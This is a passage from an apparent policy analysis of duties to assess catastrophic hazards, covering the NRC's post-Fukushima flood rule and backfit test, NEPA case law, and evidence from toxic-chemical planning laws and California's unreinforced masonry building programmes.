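NRC staff had already used this test to drop one requirement from their own draft. The requirement covered software for estimating radiation doses when several reactors or fuel pools at one site release radioactive material together. The staff judged that such accidents contributed very little to a plant's overall risk, so the software could not substantially increase protection. Operating plants had already installed the software and committed to maintain it, and the staff expected them to keep that commitment without a rule.

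The last two steps are much harder for a hazard that models capture poorly. Suppose that a flood above the design level would have a 1 in 10 chance of causing an accident that does $100 billion of damage, and that a plant has 20 years left to run. Protecting its equipment perfectly would cost $2 million, about the average implied by the draft rule. Without discounting, this would pay for itself if the yearly chance of the flood were at least 1 in 100,000:

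$$20 \times \frac{1}{100{,}000} \times \frac{1}{10} \times \$100\text{ billion} = \$2\text{ million}.$$

The protection is worth $20 million if the yearly chance of the flood is 1 in 10,000, as one model estimates, but only $200,000 if it is 1 in a million, as a rival model estimates. These numbers are invented, apart from the $2 million, but they show why a regulator who cannot choose between the models will struggle to prove that the benefits justify the cost. When the models are poor, the backfit test therefore favours the plant's original flood estimate, which stays in force until the regulator proves its case, even though nobody has to show that it is any more reliable.

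The exception for adequate protection avoids this difficulty, and the NRC relied on it in 2012 when it ordered the portable equipment. The 2019 dispute was largely about whether the legal minimum also included protecting that equipment against the re-evaluated hazards.

### The majority and the dissenters

*Staff Requirements*, by the commissioners' secretary (Vietti-Cook, 2019), records the majority's reasoning on staffing, communications, training and drills. The majority went through the test in order, deciding that the 2012 orders already ensured adequate protection, that the compliance exception did not apply, and that they had no basis for finding a substantial increase in protection. They left these matters to the guidance that plants were already following.

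The NRC's design criteria already require a plant to withstand the worst natural events in the historical record, with a margin to allow for the record's limited accuracy and length. Designers had traditionally provided this margin by making cautious assumptions. In the final rule, the NRC concluded that adequate protection against the re-evaluated hazards did not require operating plants to go further, and that it should consider any additional protection plant by plant. Staff could still order a change at an individual site through the section 50.54(f) process.

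There is a good case for deciding plant by plant, because sites differ greatly in their exposure to floods and a single rule might make a company spend money on a danger that a more realistic study would rule out. But the argument about margins is weaker than it looks. The re-evaluations tested whether the margin was large enough to cover the shortcomings of the historical record, as it was supposed to, and at most sites at least one flood result exceeded the level that included the margin.

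In a letter to senators, published by the NRC (2019), Baran called the decision he had dissented from "a complete U-turn", because the commissioners had repeatedly and unanimously found that standards based on the re-evaluated hazards were necessary for adequate protection. He argued that most of the earlier flood estimates were decades old and that climate change would make some of them worse. He added that the power to order changes at individual plants was never meant to replace the general rule. World Nuclear News' *NRC issues final rule on Fukushima lessons* quotes another objection, that the Fukushima accident itself resulted from a failure to act on new scientific knowledge about floods.

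Baran added that no commenter on the proposal had questioned the need to protect the equipment against the actual hazards. This is consistent with the NRC's own account, in which commenters wanted the requirement moved to a different paragraph so that companies would have more freedom in how they met it. The staff agreed and moved it in the 2016 draft. In the final rule, the NRC agreed "in part" and deleted the requirement, saying this would give companies even more flexibility.

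The majority's reliance on plant-by-plant reviews had another weakness, which neither side raised in its main argument. In March 2015, the commissioners had told staff to consider in those reviews that companies were protecting their emergency equipment against the re-evaluated flood. The staff therefore gave plants credit for protection that the staff expected the rule to require. When the commissioners deleted that requirement, they cited the reviews as the remaining safeguard, but some of the reviews depended on the protection that the requirement would have guaranteed.

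### How the reviews ended

NRC staff noticed that some companies had described planned improvements without recording them as regulatory commitments, which are written promises to the NRC. The staff thought this might be because the companies expected a binding rule. After the vote, the staff provisionally listed 21 sites where they needed more information about floods before deciding whether to order changes. They then asked each company what it had actually done.

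By August 2019, the staff had cleared all 21. At 17 of them, the company pointed to a commitment that it was still tracking or produced engineering documents for a finished modification. The other four had different histories:

- **Turkey Point, Florida:** the company formally committed to finish planned improvements to its protection against storm surge and heavy rain.
- **Comanche Peak, Texas:** the company committed to change its procedures and complete an analysis.
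- **Point Beach, Wisconsin:** the company had originally relied on portable equipment to cope with heavy rain, but in 2017 it finished protecting the exhaust stacks of an emergency generator, so it no longer needed to.
- **North Anna, Virginia:** a revised estimate of the rain hazard persuaded the company and the NRC that some earlier planned actions were unnecessary.

At least 20 of the 58 sites had therefore made or formally promised a change without an order. The true number is probably higher, since other companies may have finished their improvements before the staff drew up the list. Two Democratic senators wrote that most of the industry had already addressed the issues, though they objected to leaving the measures voluntary, according to Exchange Monitor's *Dem Senators Want Answers NRC Post Fukushima Safety Rule*.

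The NRC's letters of July and August 2019 give this overall picture:

| Status of sites in mid-2019 | Floods | Earthquakes |
|---|---|---|
| Closed, with no further regulatory action | 47 | 47 |
| Still under review or awaiting a report | 8 | 9 |
| Deferred because the owner planned to close the plant | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 58 | 59 |

The NRC ordered no changes as a result of the re-evaluations at any of the 47 sites in the first row of either column. By January 2021, it had finished reviewing all the evaluations companies had submitted. Its summaries of the final results don't give separate counts of plants that it ordered to change, that changed voluntarily and that changed nothing. No orders resulting from the re-evaluations appear in the summaries, but this is weaker evidence than a published count of zero would be.

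Companies made these voluntary changes under considerable pressure. Until January 2019, they had good reason to expect a binding rule, and the NRC could order a change at any plant whose answers it found inadequate. Under a plan that the commissioners approved in July 2015, a company could also avoid the cost of a full integrated assessment of its flood risk by committing to changes that would deal with the flood. Under R10, by contrast, a grid planner who promises a fix still has to do the same studies.

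A commitment is less secure than a legal requirement, though. NRC staff have to act to turn it into a requirement, which they can do if they think the matter is important enough. Because staff also gave credit for planned changes, some sites closed their reviews before the work was finished.

At Oconee, a South Carolina plant with a large dam about 12 miles upstream, the process took eight years even without a dispute over a rule. Occupational Health & Safety's *NRC Agrees Modifications to South Carolina Nuclear Plant Adequate If Dam Fails* (2016) reports that the NRC asked about floods, including one from a failure of the dam, in 2008. The owner, Duke Energy, took two years to complete a detailed analysis. In 2010 the NRC recorded Duke's commitments in a formal letter and inspected some interim measures. Duke submitted new flood reports after Fukushima, in 2013 and 2015, and the NRC accepted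 its modifications in 2016. The interim measures may have mattered as much as the final ones, because people were exposed to a possible dam failure for so long.

Planned closures caused another kind of delay. The owner of Davis-Besse and Perry, two plants in Ohio, had obtained deferrals because it intended to shut them down, but in July 2019 it announced that both would keep running. The NRC expected to restart its reviews, and both plants later had to complete their flood evaluations. Deferral made sense for a plant that was about to close, since an expensive study would have been useful only briefly, but the policy works only if the regulator keeps track of owners who change their minds.

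### Europe's stress tests

In the European "stress tests" of 2011 and 2012, regulators had operators estimate how far an earthquake or flood could exceed the design basis before a plant lost a vital safety function. Engineers can often find this limit without knowing how likely the event is. For example, if a small increase in water level would disable all the emergency generators, it may be worth raising the generators whichever flood model is right. In its letters, the NRC instead focused first on how large the hazard might be, and then on the plant's ability to withstand it.

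National regulators checked the operators' reports, and experts from other countries then reviewed the regulators' findings. The exercise could not itself compel a plant to change. Each country drew up an action plan, and its own regulator decided what to require. France's regulator ordered plants to create a "hardened core" of essential equipment that could survive events beyond the design basis. This equipment had a similar purpose to the protection that the NRC's majority declined to require, but it was more extensive than a set of portable pumps and generators.

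### Possible changes to the rule

The US rule may not be permanent. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale and issue the final versions within 18 months, by November 2026. The order did not single out section 50.155 for repeal, but the revision is broad enough to change that section or the backfit rule. Weakening section 50.155 could affect both the 2012 requirements for portable equipment and the protection that equipment needs.

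## What gives a duty to consider measures legal force?

A grid planner can satisfy R10 with a careless evaluation, because NERC penalises only a missing one. US courts look more closely at the studies that agencies write under the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA). NEPA requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major decisions but leaves them free to choose a harmful option. It does not bind companies, but it affects those that need a federal licence or permit. The Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* (2025) reports that more than 100,000 federal actions a year are subject to NEPA and calls the act one of the most frequently litigated federal environmental statutes.

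NEPA requires an agency to write an environmental impact statement if its decision may significantly affect the environment. The statement describes the likely effects, any harm the agency cannot avoid and the alternatives to its proposal. NEPA has no general provision for lawsuits, so opponents usually sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside "arbitrary" or "capricious" decisions. The judge decides whether the agency considered the relevant factors and gave a reasonable explanation that fits its evidence, not whether it made the right choice.

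### A hard look at a ski resort

Courts call this duty a "hard look" at the consequences. Its limits come from a dispute over Sandy Butte, a 6,000-foot mountain in a national forest in Washington State, where a developer applied in 1978 to build a ski resort. In an impact statement of almost 150 pages, the Forest Service compared five options, from no development to a resort with 16 lifts and room for 10,500 skiers. It predicted that wood smoke from new buildings in the valley would pollute the air and that many species would decline. It also listed ways to reduce the harm, such as limiting the number of wood stoves, but called them conceptual and left many of them to the county government.

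Four groups sued over the Forest Service's approval of a resort, and an appeals court ruled that the agency had to develop the necessary mitigation measures before granting the permit. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989). It held that an agency must discuss mitigation in enough detail to show that it has fairly evaluated the consequences, but need not write a complete plan or adopt one. The Court read NEPA as prohibiting "uninformed" rather than "unwise" decisions, so the Forest Service could lawfully have approved the resort even if it expected to lose the valley's entire herd of mule deer.

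The U.S. Supreme Court required the discussion because nobody can judge how serious a harm is without knowing how easily someone could prevent it. The same reasoning applies to a grid planner who finds a cascading blackout. If the planner's evaluation gives the cost and effect of each measure instead of just listing the options, readers can tell whether the planner refused to spend $50,000 or $500 million. The magistrate who first heard the Sandy Butte case said that merely listing measures was generally inadequate, though he accepted the Forest Service's statement as slightly more than a list.

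The justices also noted that much of the pollution would come from private building outside the forest, which only state and local governments could control. The impact statement warned those governments early enough for them to plan their own measures. An assessment can therefore be useful even if its author has no power to fix the problem, provided that those with the power can read it.

### From worst cases to credible evidence

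In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House body that oversees NEPA, wrote regulations for harms an agency could not predict. If important information was unavailable or too expensive to obtain, the agency had to describe the worst case and say how likely it was. In 1983 an appeals court applied this rule to a planned oil port in Galveston Bay, Texas, and required the Army Corps of Engineers to analyse the loss of a supertanker's entire cargo there.

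The council dropped the rule in 1986. Critics had complained that a worst case has no limit, since its author can always add another misfortune. Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies risk perception, told the council that nobody knew how to do a worst-case analysis. The council also found that lawsuits had forced agencies to spend time on studies that decision-makers didn't consider useful, and it feared that speculative harms would distort decisions.

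Under the replacement rule, an agency had to summarise the credible scientific evidence and evaluate the harm with methods that scientists generally accept. It still had to describe remote but severe effects. The groups in the Sandy Butte case wanted the old worst-case analysis, but the U.S. Supreme Court held that NEPA itself had never required such an analysis and that the council had good reasons for the change.

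The 1986 test works well when scientists disagree about the evidence. For the dam with two rival flood models, an agency could present both models and the evidence for each, which would tell readers more than a description of a flooded valley. The test works less well when there is no accepted method, because the agency may have very little evidence to summarise, and the least understood hazard could then get the shortest discussion.

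On 24 March 1989, while the justices were preparing their opinion, the tanker *Exxon Valdez* struck a reef in Alaska and spilled more than ten million gallons of oil. The law review comment *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council and the New "Worst Case Analysis" Regulation* calls the timing ironic because the spill overwhelmed containment efforts. But tankers had run aground before, so the credible-evidence test could have covered such a spill too. A regulator could also address the complaint about limitless worst cases by setting a physical limit, such as the full cargo of the largest ship that uses the port. Agencies could describe that spill without agreeing on its probability.

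### Severe accidents at nuclear plants

The NRC has to comply with NEPA when it licenses a reactor. In the 1980s it licensed the Limerick plant, about 25 miles from Philadelphia, and a citizens' group called Limerick Ecology Action sued. The group argued, among other things, that the NRC had not properly considered "severe accident mitigation design alternatives", which are changes to a plant's design that would make an accident beyond its design basis less likely or less damaging. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Limerick Ecology Action v. NRC*, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit held in 1989 that the law on atomic energy did not exempt the NRC from NEPA, and that the agency had failed to consider the alternatives adequately.

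The group also wanted the NRC to study the risk of sabotage. The court sided with the agency on this point because the group had not shown that anyone could meaningfully estimate the risk. The lack of a good model therefore removed a potentially catastrophic hazard from the duty. The commissioners later suggested that NRC staff explore definitions of "remote and speculative", which would help the agency decide which other accidents it could leave out.

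For the accidents that remain, the analysis compares the cost of each measure with the risk it would avert:

1. Analysts use the plant's risk model to estimate the yearly chance of a severe accident and the damage it would do. The damage includes radiation doses, lost property, the clean-up and replacement electricity.
2. They multiply the chance by the damage and by the plant's remaining years. This gives the value of removing all the risk, and they discard any measure that costs more.
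3. They rerun the model for each remaining measure to see how much of the risk it would remove.
4. They compare the value of that reduction with the measure's cost.

Suppose a plant has 20 years left to run, with a 1 in a million chance each year of a severe accident that would do $100 billion of damage. Removing all the risk would be worth $2 million, without discounting. The table gives the value of three hypothetical measures at this risk estimate and at one five times higher.

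| Measure | Cost | Share of risk removed | Value if the chance is 1 in a million | Value if the chance is 5 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup pump | $400,000 | 30% | $600,000 | $3m |
| Operator training | $100,000 | 2% | $40,000 | $200,000 |
| Filtered vent | $5m | 60% | $1.2m | $6m |

At the lower estimate, only the pump is worth buying, and the analysts discard the vent at the second step without studying it. At the higher estimate, all three are worth buying. A company that published only its conclusions could call the vent uneconomic, and outsiders could not tell that this conclusion depended on one uncertain number. If it published its inputs, an opponent could redo the calculation in minutes.

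Even if the analysis supports installing the pump, NEPA doesn't require the NRC to order the installation. At an existing plant, an order would still have to satisfy the backfit rule. The analysis therefore has the same legal status as the Forest Service's discussion of wood stoves.

The Limerick ruling led to a new analysis but did not change the licensing decision. By August 1989, six months after the judgment, NRC staff had evaluated further design features for the plant and reported no significant new information that bore on its licensing. When the plant's owner, Exelon, applied for a licence renewal, the NRC ruled in 2012 that the company didn't have to repeat this site-specific analysis, because the agency had already considered such design features before it issued the original licences.

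The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, argued that new information had made the 1989 study out of date. The NRC treated this as a challenge to its rules, which opponents may not bring in an individual licensing case. The exemption saved work, but it let a plant operate for decades on a risk comparison made when the plant was new. TPL-008-1 is better in this respect because it requires planners to repeat the assessment every five years.

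### What makes reasons testable

Courts can enforce NEPA because several features of the process let someone other than the agency test its reasoning. R10 has few of them:

| Feature | Under NEPA, as courts have traditionally applied it | Under R10 |
|---|---|---|
| Record | The court reviews the documents behind the decision | The planner keeps evidence for five years or one cycle, whichever is longer |
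| Method | The agency has to explain how it reached its results | The planner sets its own criteria for a cascade |
| Publication | The public can read and comment on the statement | Other grid bodies can request the results |
| Outside challenger | Anyone with a concrete interest at stake can sue | The standard provides for none |
| Expert reviewer | Other agencies comment, and challengers can submit expert criticism | Auditors check that an evaluation exists |
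| Remedy | A court can cancel the decision | NERC can penalise a missing evaluation |

A written record stops an agency from inventing better reasons after someone sues, and a stated method lets the challenger find a specific error. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of a 2023 case in which Los Angeles challenged the Federal Aviation Administration's study of construction noise. The agency had calculated the noise as if only one machine would run at a time. The court called this a fundamental error, and a judge needs no training in acoustics to see it. If the agency had written only that the noise would be acceptable, the city would have had much less to attack.

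Publication lets people tell the agency things it doesn't know. At Sandy Butte, the Forest Service circulated a draft, and the final statement included criticism from the state's Department of Game. Challengers normally have to raise their objections at this stage, so the agency can correct an error before a court considers it.

To sue, a challenger needs standing, which means a concrete injury that the decision would cause and a court could remedy. Losing the enjoyment of a valley where one hikes can be enough, but a general grievance about government conduct is not. This test suits projects with identifiable neighbours, such as a ski resort or a reactor. When a hazard would affect a whole country, challengers may find it harder to show that the threat is concrete enough and that a better study could reduce it. A statute can avoid some of this difficulty by assigning the review to a public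 body, which wouldn't need to show an injury to demand answers.

The weakest feature of NEPA review is that judges lack expertise. They therefore tend to defer to an agency on technical questions, which matter most for a low-confidence hazard. A court can easily tell that an agency ignored a rival flood model, but it will struggle to judge whether the agency had good reasons to prefer its own. An independent expert body could examine the choice of model directly.

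Everyone involved has a reason to take the duty seriously because a court can cancel a decision that violates it. According to the Congressional Research Service, courts regard cancellation as the ordinary remedy, though they can also send the study back while leaving the decision in effect. After a cancellation, the agency can make the same decision again if it does a better study, so the duty remains procedural. But a careless study can delay the decision by years.

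### Paper and delay

That threat also underlies the main complaint about NEPA. In December 2021, the Surface Transportation Board, which regulates railways, approved an 88-mile line to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. Its impact statement was more than 3,600 pages long, but an appeals court cancelled the approval in August 2023 because the board had not sufficiently examined the effects of the extra oil drilling and refining that the line would encourage. The Supreme Court reversed that decision on 29 May 2025, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. By then, according to the opinion in Rieders Travis' *Administrative Law-NEPA-Deference to Administration*, construction had not begun.

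Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for the majority that courts had slowed or blocked many projects and had led agencies to write longer statements for fear of being sued. Howe, in *Supreme Court limits scope of environmental review*, quotes his description of NEPA as "a blunt and haphazard tool" for opponents. Agencies do have this incentive, because a court may cancel a decision if the study left something out but not if it is too long. Cautious lawyers will therefore advise adding material, which can make the few findings that matter harder to find.

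It is less clear how often this happens. Bloomberg Law's *Kavanaugh Urges NEPA Course Correction Courts Should Listen* cites a 17-year delay at a gold mine in Alaska, but it was written by lawyers who represented a mining association in the case and have an interest in the argument. One extreme example is also weak evidence about the typical project. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) cites a survey of 1,499 court cases by John Ruple and Kayla Race, who found that opponents had challenged only one in 450 NEPA decisions between 2001 and 2013. Agencies won most NEPA cases. A critical article from the Cato Institute, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), notes that the Supreme Court has never ruled for a challenger.

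The ratio of one lawsuit to 450 decisions is reassuring about routine decisions but is weak evidence about large projects. The survey's figures imply about 115 cases and 52,000 decisions a year, and most decisions under NEPA need only a brief review. Suppose agencies issue 250 full impact statements a year and 50 of the lawsuits concern them. Opponents would then be challenging one in five statements, even though the overall ratio would still be one in 450. The ratio also leaves out the time agencies spend writing defensively to avoid lawsuits. A high success rate in court is also hard to interpret, because agencies may win because their studies are good, because their studies are very long, or because judges defer to them.

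Columbia Law School also cites a study by David Adelman that is more relevant to large projects. He found that most federal energy infrastructure projects went through streamlined procedures or avoided federal regulation altogether. Full impact statements are therefore unlikely to delay most energy projects, but the minority that need one could still face long delays.

To limit paperwork, Congress now generally requires agencies to finish impact statements within two years and caps their length at 150 to 300 pages. These limits could force agencies to concentrate on the most serious effects, or give them an excuse to omit an improbable catastrophe that would take 50 pages to explain.

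### Weaker review since 2025

*Seven County* also reduced the courts' power to test an agency's reasons. All eight justices who took part agreed that the railway board had done enough, but only four joined Kavanaugh's opinion. Under that opinion, judges must give agencies "substantial deference" on what to study, in how much detail and with which alternatives, as long as their choices are reasonable. An agency can also leave out the effects of separate projects, such as new oil wells. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Deference Squared* (2025), the other three justices would have decided the case on the narrower ground that the law didn't allow the board to reject the railway over what its trains would carry, so studying the consequences of the oil couldn't have affected its decision.

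Such a study wouldn't help the board decide, but it could still help others. The impact statement for Sandy Butte was useful to county officials because it covered construction that the Forest Service didn't control. If agencies leave out every effect that other people would have to prevent, those people may never be warned.

Columbia Law School argues that meaningful review survives, because a court can still reject a study that misses something major or appears to be in bad faith. That seems right for gross errors like the single noisy machine. Review is less likely to help a challenger who thinks the agency chose the wrong model of a rare disaster, because courts now defer most to choices of that kind. The remedy is also weaker. Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision* notes that an agency's approval may now stand while the agency corrects a defective study.

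The Council on Environmental Quality withdrew all its NEPA regulations, effective 11 April 2025. The withdrawn rules included the successor to the worst-case requirement, so the council no longer has a binding rule on how agencies should treat a catastrophe that science can't predict well. Each agency now sets its own procedures, and courts defer to many of the choices agencies make under them.

The NRC proposed its own changes on 7 July 2026. It would abolish its list of actions that always need a full impact statement and would exempt more types of decision from detailed review, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NRC to make revisions to NEPA use in recent executive order* (2026). *NRC Proposes Sweeping NEPA Overhaul* (Kriha, Hill and Craddock, 2026) reports that the proposal would also let licence applicants prepare the environmental documents. The law firm K&L Gates warns in *Navigating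 Nuclear* (2026) that narrower NRC reviews could leave more work for applicants and other agencies, which would reduce the saving.

The proposal would focus reviews on radiological effects that the NRC has the power to regulate, as Harvard EELP's *NRC Proposed Rule Narrowing NEPA Requirements* (2026) explains. Severe reactor accidents are radiological, so this focus alone wouldn't exclude them. A procedural change may matter more for such accidents. The NRC would no longer have to publish a draft impact statement, according to Nuclear News' *NRC addresses NEPA proposed rule in public meeting* (2026). Without a draft, an outside engineer who would dispute the accident frequency in a company's analysis might not see it until the NRC had finished its review.

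## Do organisations reduce a hazard when they are only required to study it?

Organisations often reduce routine pollution when they are only required to study it. In the 1990s, 14 US states adopted laws that made factories review their use of toxic chemicals and plan how to reduce the risk, and these factories then cut their releases by more than those elsewhere. The record for rare disasters is worse. Some Californian cities made the owners of dangerous brick buildings assess the earthquake risk but let them decide whether to strengthen them. By 2006, after about 16 years, owners had strengthened only 16% of those buildings.

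### Factories that had to write a plan

Regulators usually tell a company which equipment to install or what result to achieve. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, describe a third approach, which requires the company to analyse its own hazards and plan how to manage them. They recommend it where regulators can't easily measure the result and companies differ too much for one technology to suit them all. A low-confidence hazard often meets the first condition, since no inspector can measure a plant's yearly chance of a catastrophe. Some management-based rules also require the company to carry out its plan, but others, like R10, require only the paperwork.

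The state laws on toxic chemicals are an unusually good test, because thousands of factories had to plan and thousands of others did not. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) followed just over 31,000 manufacturing plants across the United States and compared changes at plants under the new laws with changes at plants elsewhere. If releases fall by 40% in a state with a planning law and by 20% in states without one, for example, the law can account for at most the difference. Bennear found that plants under the laws reduced the total weight of toxic chemicals they released by more than other plants did. They were also more likely to reduce pollution at its source, for instance by changing a production process to use less solvent.

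This research is usually cited for an extra fall of about 30%, which faded roughly six years after a state adopted its law. Plants may have run out of cheap improvements, in which case they will find less to improve each time they repeat the planning. Or plants in other states may have caught up, in which case the law brought forward changes that were coming anyway, which is a smaller benefit.

States chose whether to pass these laws, which weakens the comparison. A state that had become more worried about pollution might also have begun to inspect factories more strictly or given companies reason to expect tougher rules. Comparing changes removes any fixed differences between states, but not differences that arose at the same time as the law.

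The data also came from the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register in which plants report their own releases. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* notes that closer monitoring can push reported releases up or down, depending on how well regulators can verify them. A planning law could similarly lead a plant to find and report emissions it had overlooked, which would hide part of the law's benefit, or to report progress it had not made.

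*The Impact of Pollution Prevention* makes it more plausible that the falls were real. It examines 370,000 projects to reduce pollution at its source and compares each targeted chemical with other chemicals at the same plant, or with the same chemical at other plants in the industry. The average project cut releases of the targeted chemical by 9% to 16% in its first year. These figures are also self-reported, but they offer a believable explanation for the falls, which is that planning leads to projects that reduce releases.

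Massachusetts's Toxics Use Reduction Act closely resembles an assessment-only tier. Companies that use large quantities of toxic chemicals must trace them through their plants and write a plan that evaluates ways to use less. A state-authorised planner certifies the plan, but the company doesn't have to carry it out and the public can't read it. Even so, Coglianese and Lazer report that about 80% of the plants in one survey said they had completed at least some of the projects they had identified.

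That percentage is less impressive than it sounds, because the survey counted a plant that completed one trivial project the same as a plant that redesigned its whole production line. The survey also could not identify which projects the plants would have done without the law. The state credited the law with at least part of a 41% fall in the use of toxic chemicals between 1990 and 1999, and of an 87% fall in emissions. But emissions also fell faster than the national average in many other New England states, which had no comparable programme. Bennear's comparison across states is better evidence than either figure.

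### When a duty to plan is enough

Coglianese and Lazer explain the Massachusetts result with a simple model. A company first decides whether to plan, knowing what planning will cost but not what it will find. After planning, it learns how much it would gain or lose by carrying out the plan. There are four possible cases:

| Company's expected gain from planning | Company's gain from carrying out the plan | What the regulator has to require |
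|---|---|---|
| More than planning costs | Positive | Nothing |
| Less than planning costs | Positive | Planning |
| More than planning costs | Negative | Action |
| Less than planning costs | Negative | Planning and action |

They place the Massachusetts law in the second row. To adapt their example, suppose a study has a 10% chance of finding a change worth $1 million to the company and otherwise finds nothing useful. The expected gain is $100,000. If the study costs $150,000, the company won't do it voluntarily. If the law requires the study, one company in ten will find the change and make it without being required to. The average company loses $50,000, so the law is worthwhile if the public gains more than that per company.

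The same model provides the best argument for not mandating action. Suppose the study also has a 10% chance of revealing a hazard that the regulator will make the company spend $2 million to fix. The expected result of the study then changes from a gain of $100,000 to a loss of $100,000, before counting the cost of the study itself. The company now has a reason not to do the study. If the law requires one, the company has a reason to do it carelessly, or to leave out of its report any hazard that an inspector is unlikely to find. An assessment-only tier removes this motive for concealment, as long as the company doesn't expect the regulator to use the results against it later.

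However, Coglianese and Lazer think the fourth row is probably the most common. Such a company won't study the hazard properly unless forced to, and won't act on the study either. Eastmere Power was in this position when it bore only a tenth of the damage from an ice storm. For such companies, the regulator has to require action and be able to check the study behind it.

### California's brick buildings

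Earthquakes can kill people in and around unreinforced masonry buildings, whose brick walls have no steel to hold them together. The walls may pull away from the floors and roof, which then collapse. In 1986, California required 365 cities and counties in its most dangerous earthquake zone to list these buildings and set up a programme to reduce the losses. The law recommended making owners strengthen the buildings, but let each city or county decide. They chose differently, so we can compare the results of several duties applied to the same kind of building.

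The California Seismic Safety Commission's *Status of the Unreinforced Masonry Building Law* (2006) gives these totals:

| Local programme | Duty on the owner | Buildings | Strengthened | Demolished | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | Strengthen the building or otherwise reduce the risk by a deadline | 19,043 | 70% | 17% | 87% |
| Voluntary | Assess the risk and state any plans in a public letter | 1,269 | 16% | 8% | 24% |
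| Notification only | None, but the city writes to warn the owner | 1,487 | 7% | 6% | 13% |
| Other | Various | 3,737 | 15% | 11% | 26% |
| None yet | None | 409 | 4% | 27% | 31% |

The voluntary programmes come closest to an assessment-only tier. They demanded somewhat more than R10 does, because owners had to state their plans publicly, yet owners left about three-quarters of the buildings unchanged. Notification achieved even less. Seattle had no active programme, and *URM Bearing Wall Building Seismic Risk Mitigation on the West Coast* (Paxton, Turner and colleagues, 2015) reports that owners there fully upgraded about 5% of such buildings between 1990 and 2007 and demolished another 7%. That 12% total is almost the same as the 13% under notification, so the warning letters may have changed very little.

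Nearly all of the 31% in the last row of the table is demolitions. Owners had strengthened only 15 of the 409 buildings. An owner may demolish an old building because the land is valuable, so strengthening is a better measure of concern about earthquakes, and the row is weaker evidence against non-mandatory programmes than it first appears. Measured by strengthening, voluntary programmes did better than notification, and notification did slightly better than no programme.

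#### Did the mandate make the difference?

Cities chose their own programmes, and those that chose a mandate may have had richer owners, more determined officials or a stronger fear of earthquakes. Los Angeles also dominates the mandatory group with 8,080 buildings, and owners there had strengthened or demolished nearly all of them. Without Los Angeles, the mandatory rate falls from 87% to about 77%, which is still three times the voluntary rate.

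Napa is a better test because it tried both approaches. The city first notified owners and offered grants towards design fees, and by 2003 owners had strengthened 11 of the 46 buildings it had identified (24%). In 2006 it required all owners to strengthen their buildings within three years. Paxton and colleagues report that, of 54 buildings, 87% were eventually strengthened and 6% were demolished. This comparison avoids the differences between cities, although an earthquake in nearby Yountville in 2000 had alarmed the council and may have alarmed owners too. When a larger earthquake struck Napa in August 2014, inspectors declared all four remaining unstrengthened buildings unsafe, and two had partly collapsed. Some strengthened buildings also performed poorly.

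Palo Alto is the main exception. The city failed to introduce a mandate in 1982, and in 1986 it required owners to assess their buildings instead. Each owner had to hire a structural engineer to report on the necessary upgrades, submit the report to the city and tell the building's occupants that they could read it. Within a year, the owner also had to tell the city in writing what they intended to do. Owners eventually strengthened 46% of the city's 46 masonry buildings and demolished 30%.

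The city offered incentives, but few owners used them. Paxton and colleagues attribute the result mainly to the public reports. Owners advertised their improvements to tenants, and some tenants helped pay for the work or moved out during construction. Publishing the reports had turned a danger to other people into a commercial problem for the owner. R10 doesn't create this pressure, because the people a blackout would harm can't read the planner's evaluation.

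Palo Alto may not be a good model for other places, though. It had about 55,000 relatively affluent residents in 1990, and the programme covered fewer than a hundred buildings. Owners also had recent reasons to fear a mandate, because the city had already tried to impose one and a 1983 earthquake in Coalinga had severely damaged or destroyed 60% of that town's unstrengthened masonry buildings.

Self-reporting is a smaller problem in the statewide comparison because the gap is too large for ordinary reporting errors to explain. If only half of the work that mandatory cities reported was real, their rate would still be about 44%. However, only 47% of the local governments contacted in 2006 replied, so the commission used older answers for many of the others.

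The threat of later regulation probably made the voluntary programmes look more effective than they were, because an owner who expected a mandate might have strengthened a building early. By 2004 the threat of a state mandate was weak. After an earthquake at San Simeon, the commission told the governor and legislators that unreinforced masonry buildings were the state's most dangerous, but the Los Angeles Times (2004) reported that both responded coolly. Two years later the commission recommended a statewide mandate. It has not published a comprehensive update in recent years, and the City of Palo Alto notes that nobody has systematically tracked changes in the local masonry programmes since 2016.

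#### The cities' own duty

The state law, which carried no penalties, also imposed a kind of assessment duty on the cities themselves. They had to list their masonry buildings and adopt a programme, but they could choose a weak one. In January 1990, the month the programmes were due, the Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that only a quarter of the cities and counties had identified their masonry buildings and started work on a programme. But by 2006, programmes covered more than 98% of the buildings, and 134 of the 260 cities and counties with a programme had voluntarily adopted a mandate.

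More than half of these local governments went further than the law required. Some, including Long Beach in 1971 and Los Angeles in 1981, had adopted their mandates before the law existed. But Paxton and colleagues attribute much of the later progress in Long Beach to the 1986 law and its requirement to report to the state. Unlike an owner, a city council answers to the people who would be inside or beside the building, and it can order strengthening without paying for it. A duty to assess is more likely to produce action when the body that receives the results represents the people at risk.

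A duty may achieve little without enforcement. A separate state law required owners to post warning signs at the entrances to these buildings, but in 2004 only 276 buildings, about 1% of those on the lists, had signs. The legislature added penalties that year, and by 2006 the number had risen to 758.

### Safer processes in New Jersey

New Jersey required chemical plants to consider safety measures without requiring them to adopt any. In 2005 the state told some plants to review "inherently safer technology", which removes a danger instead of guarding against it. For example, a plant might replace a toxic chemical, store less of it or run a reaction at a lower pressure. In 2008 the state extended the requirement to every plant under its Toxic Catastrophe Prevention Act, according to the New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection's *Inherently Safer Technology (IST) Implementation Summary*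 (2010). Plants had to submit their reviews by September 2008.

*Inherently Safer Technology Implementation*, by two state officials (Atay and Komosinsky, 2012), reports that 85 plants had submitted reviews by January 2010. Of these, 41 (48%) chose to implement at least one measure. They implemented 143 measures, or about three and a half each.

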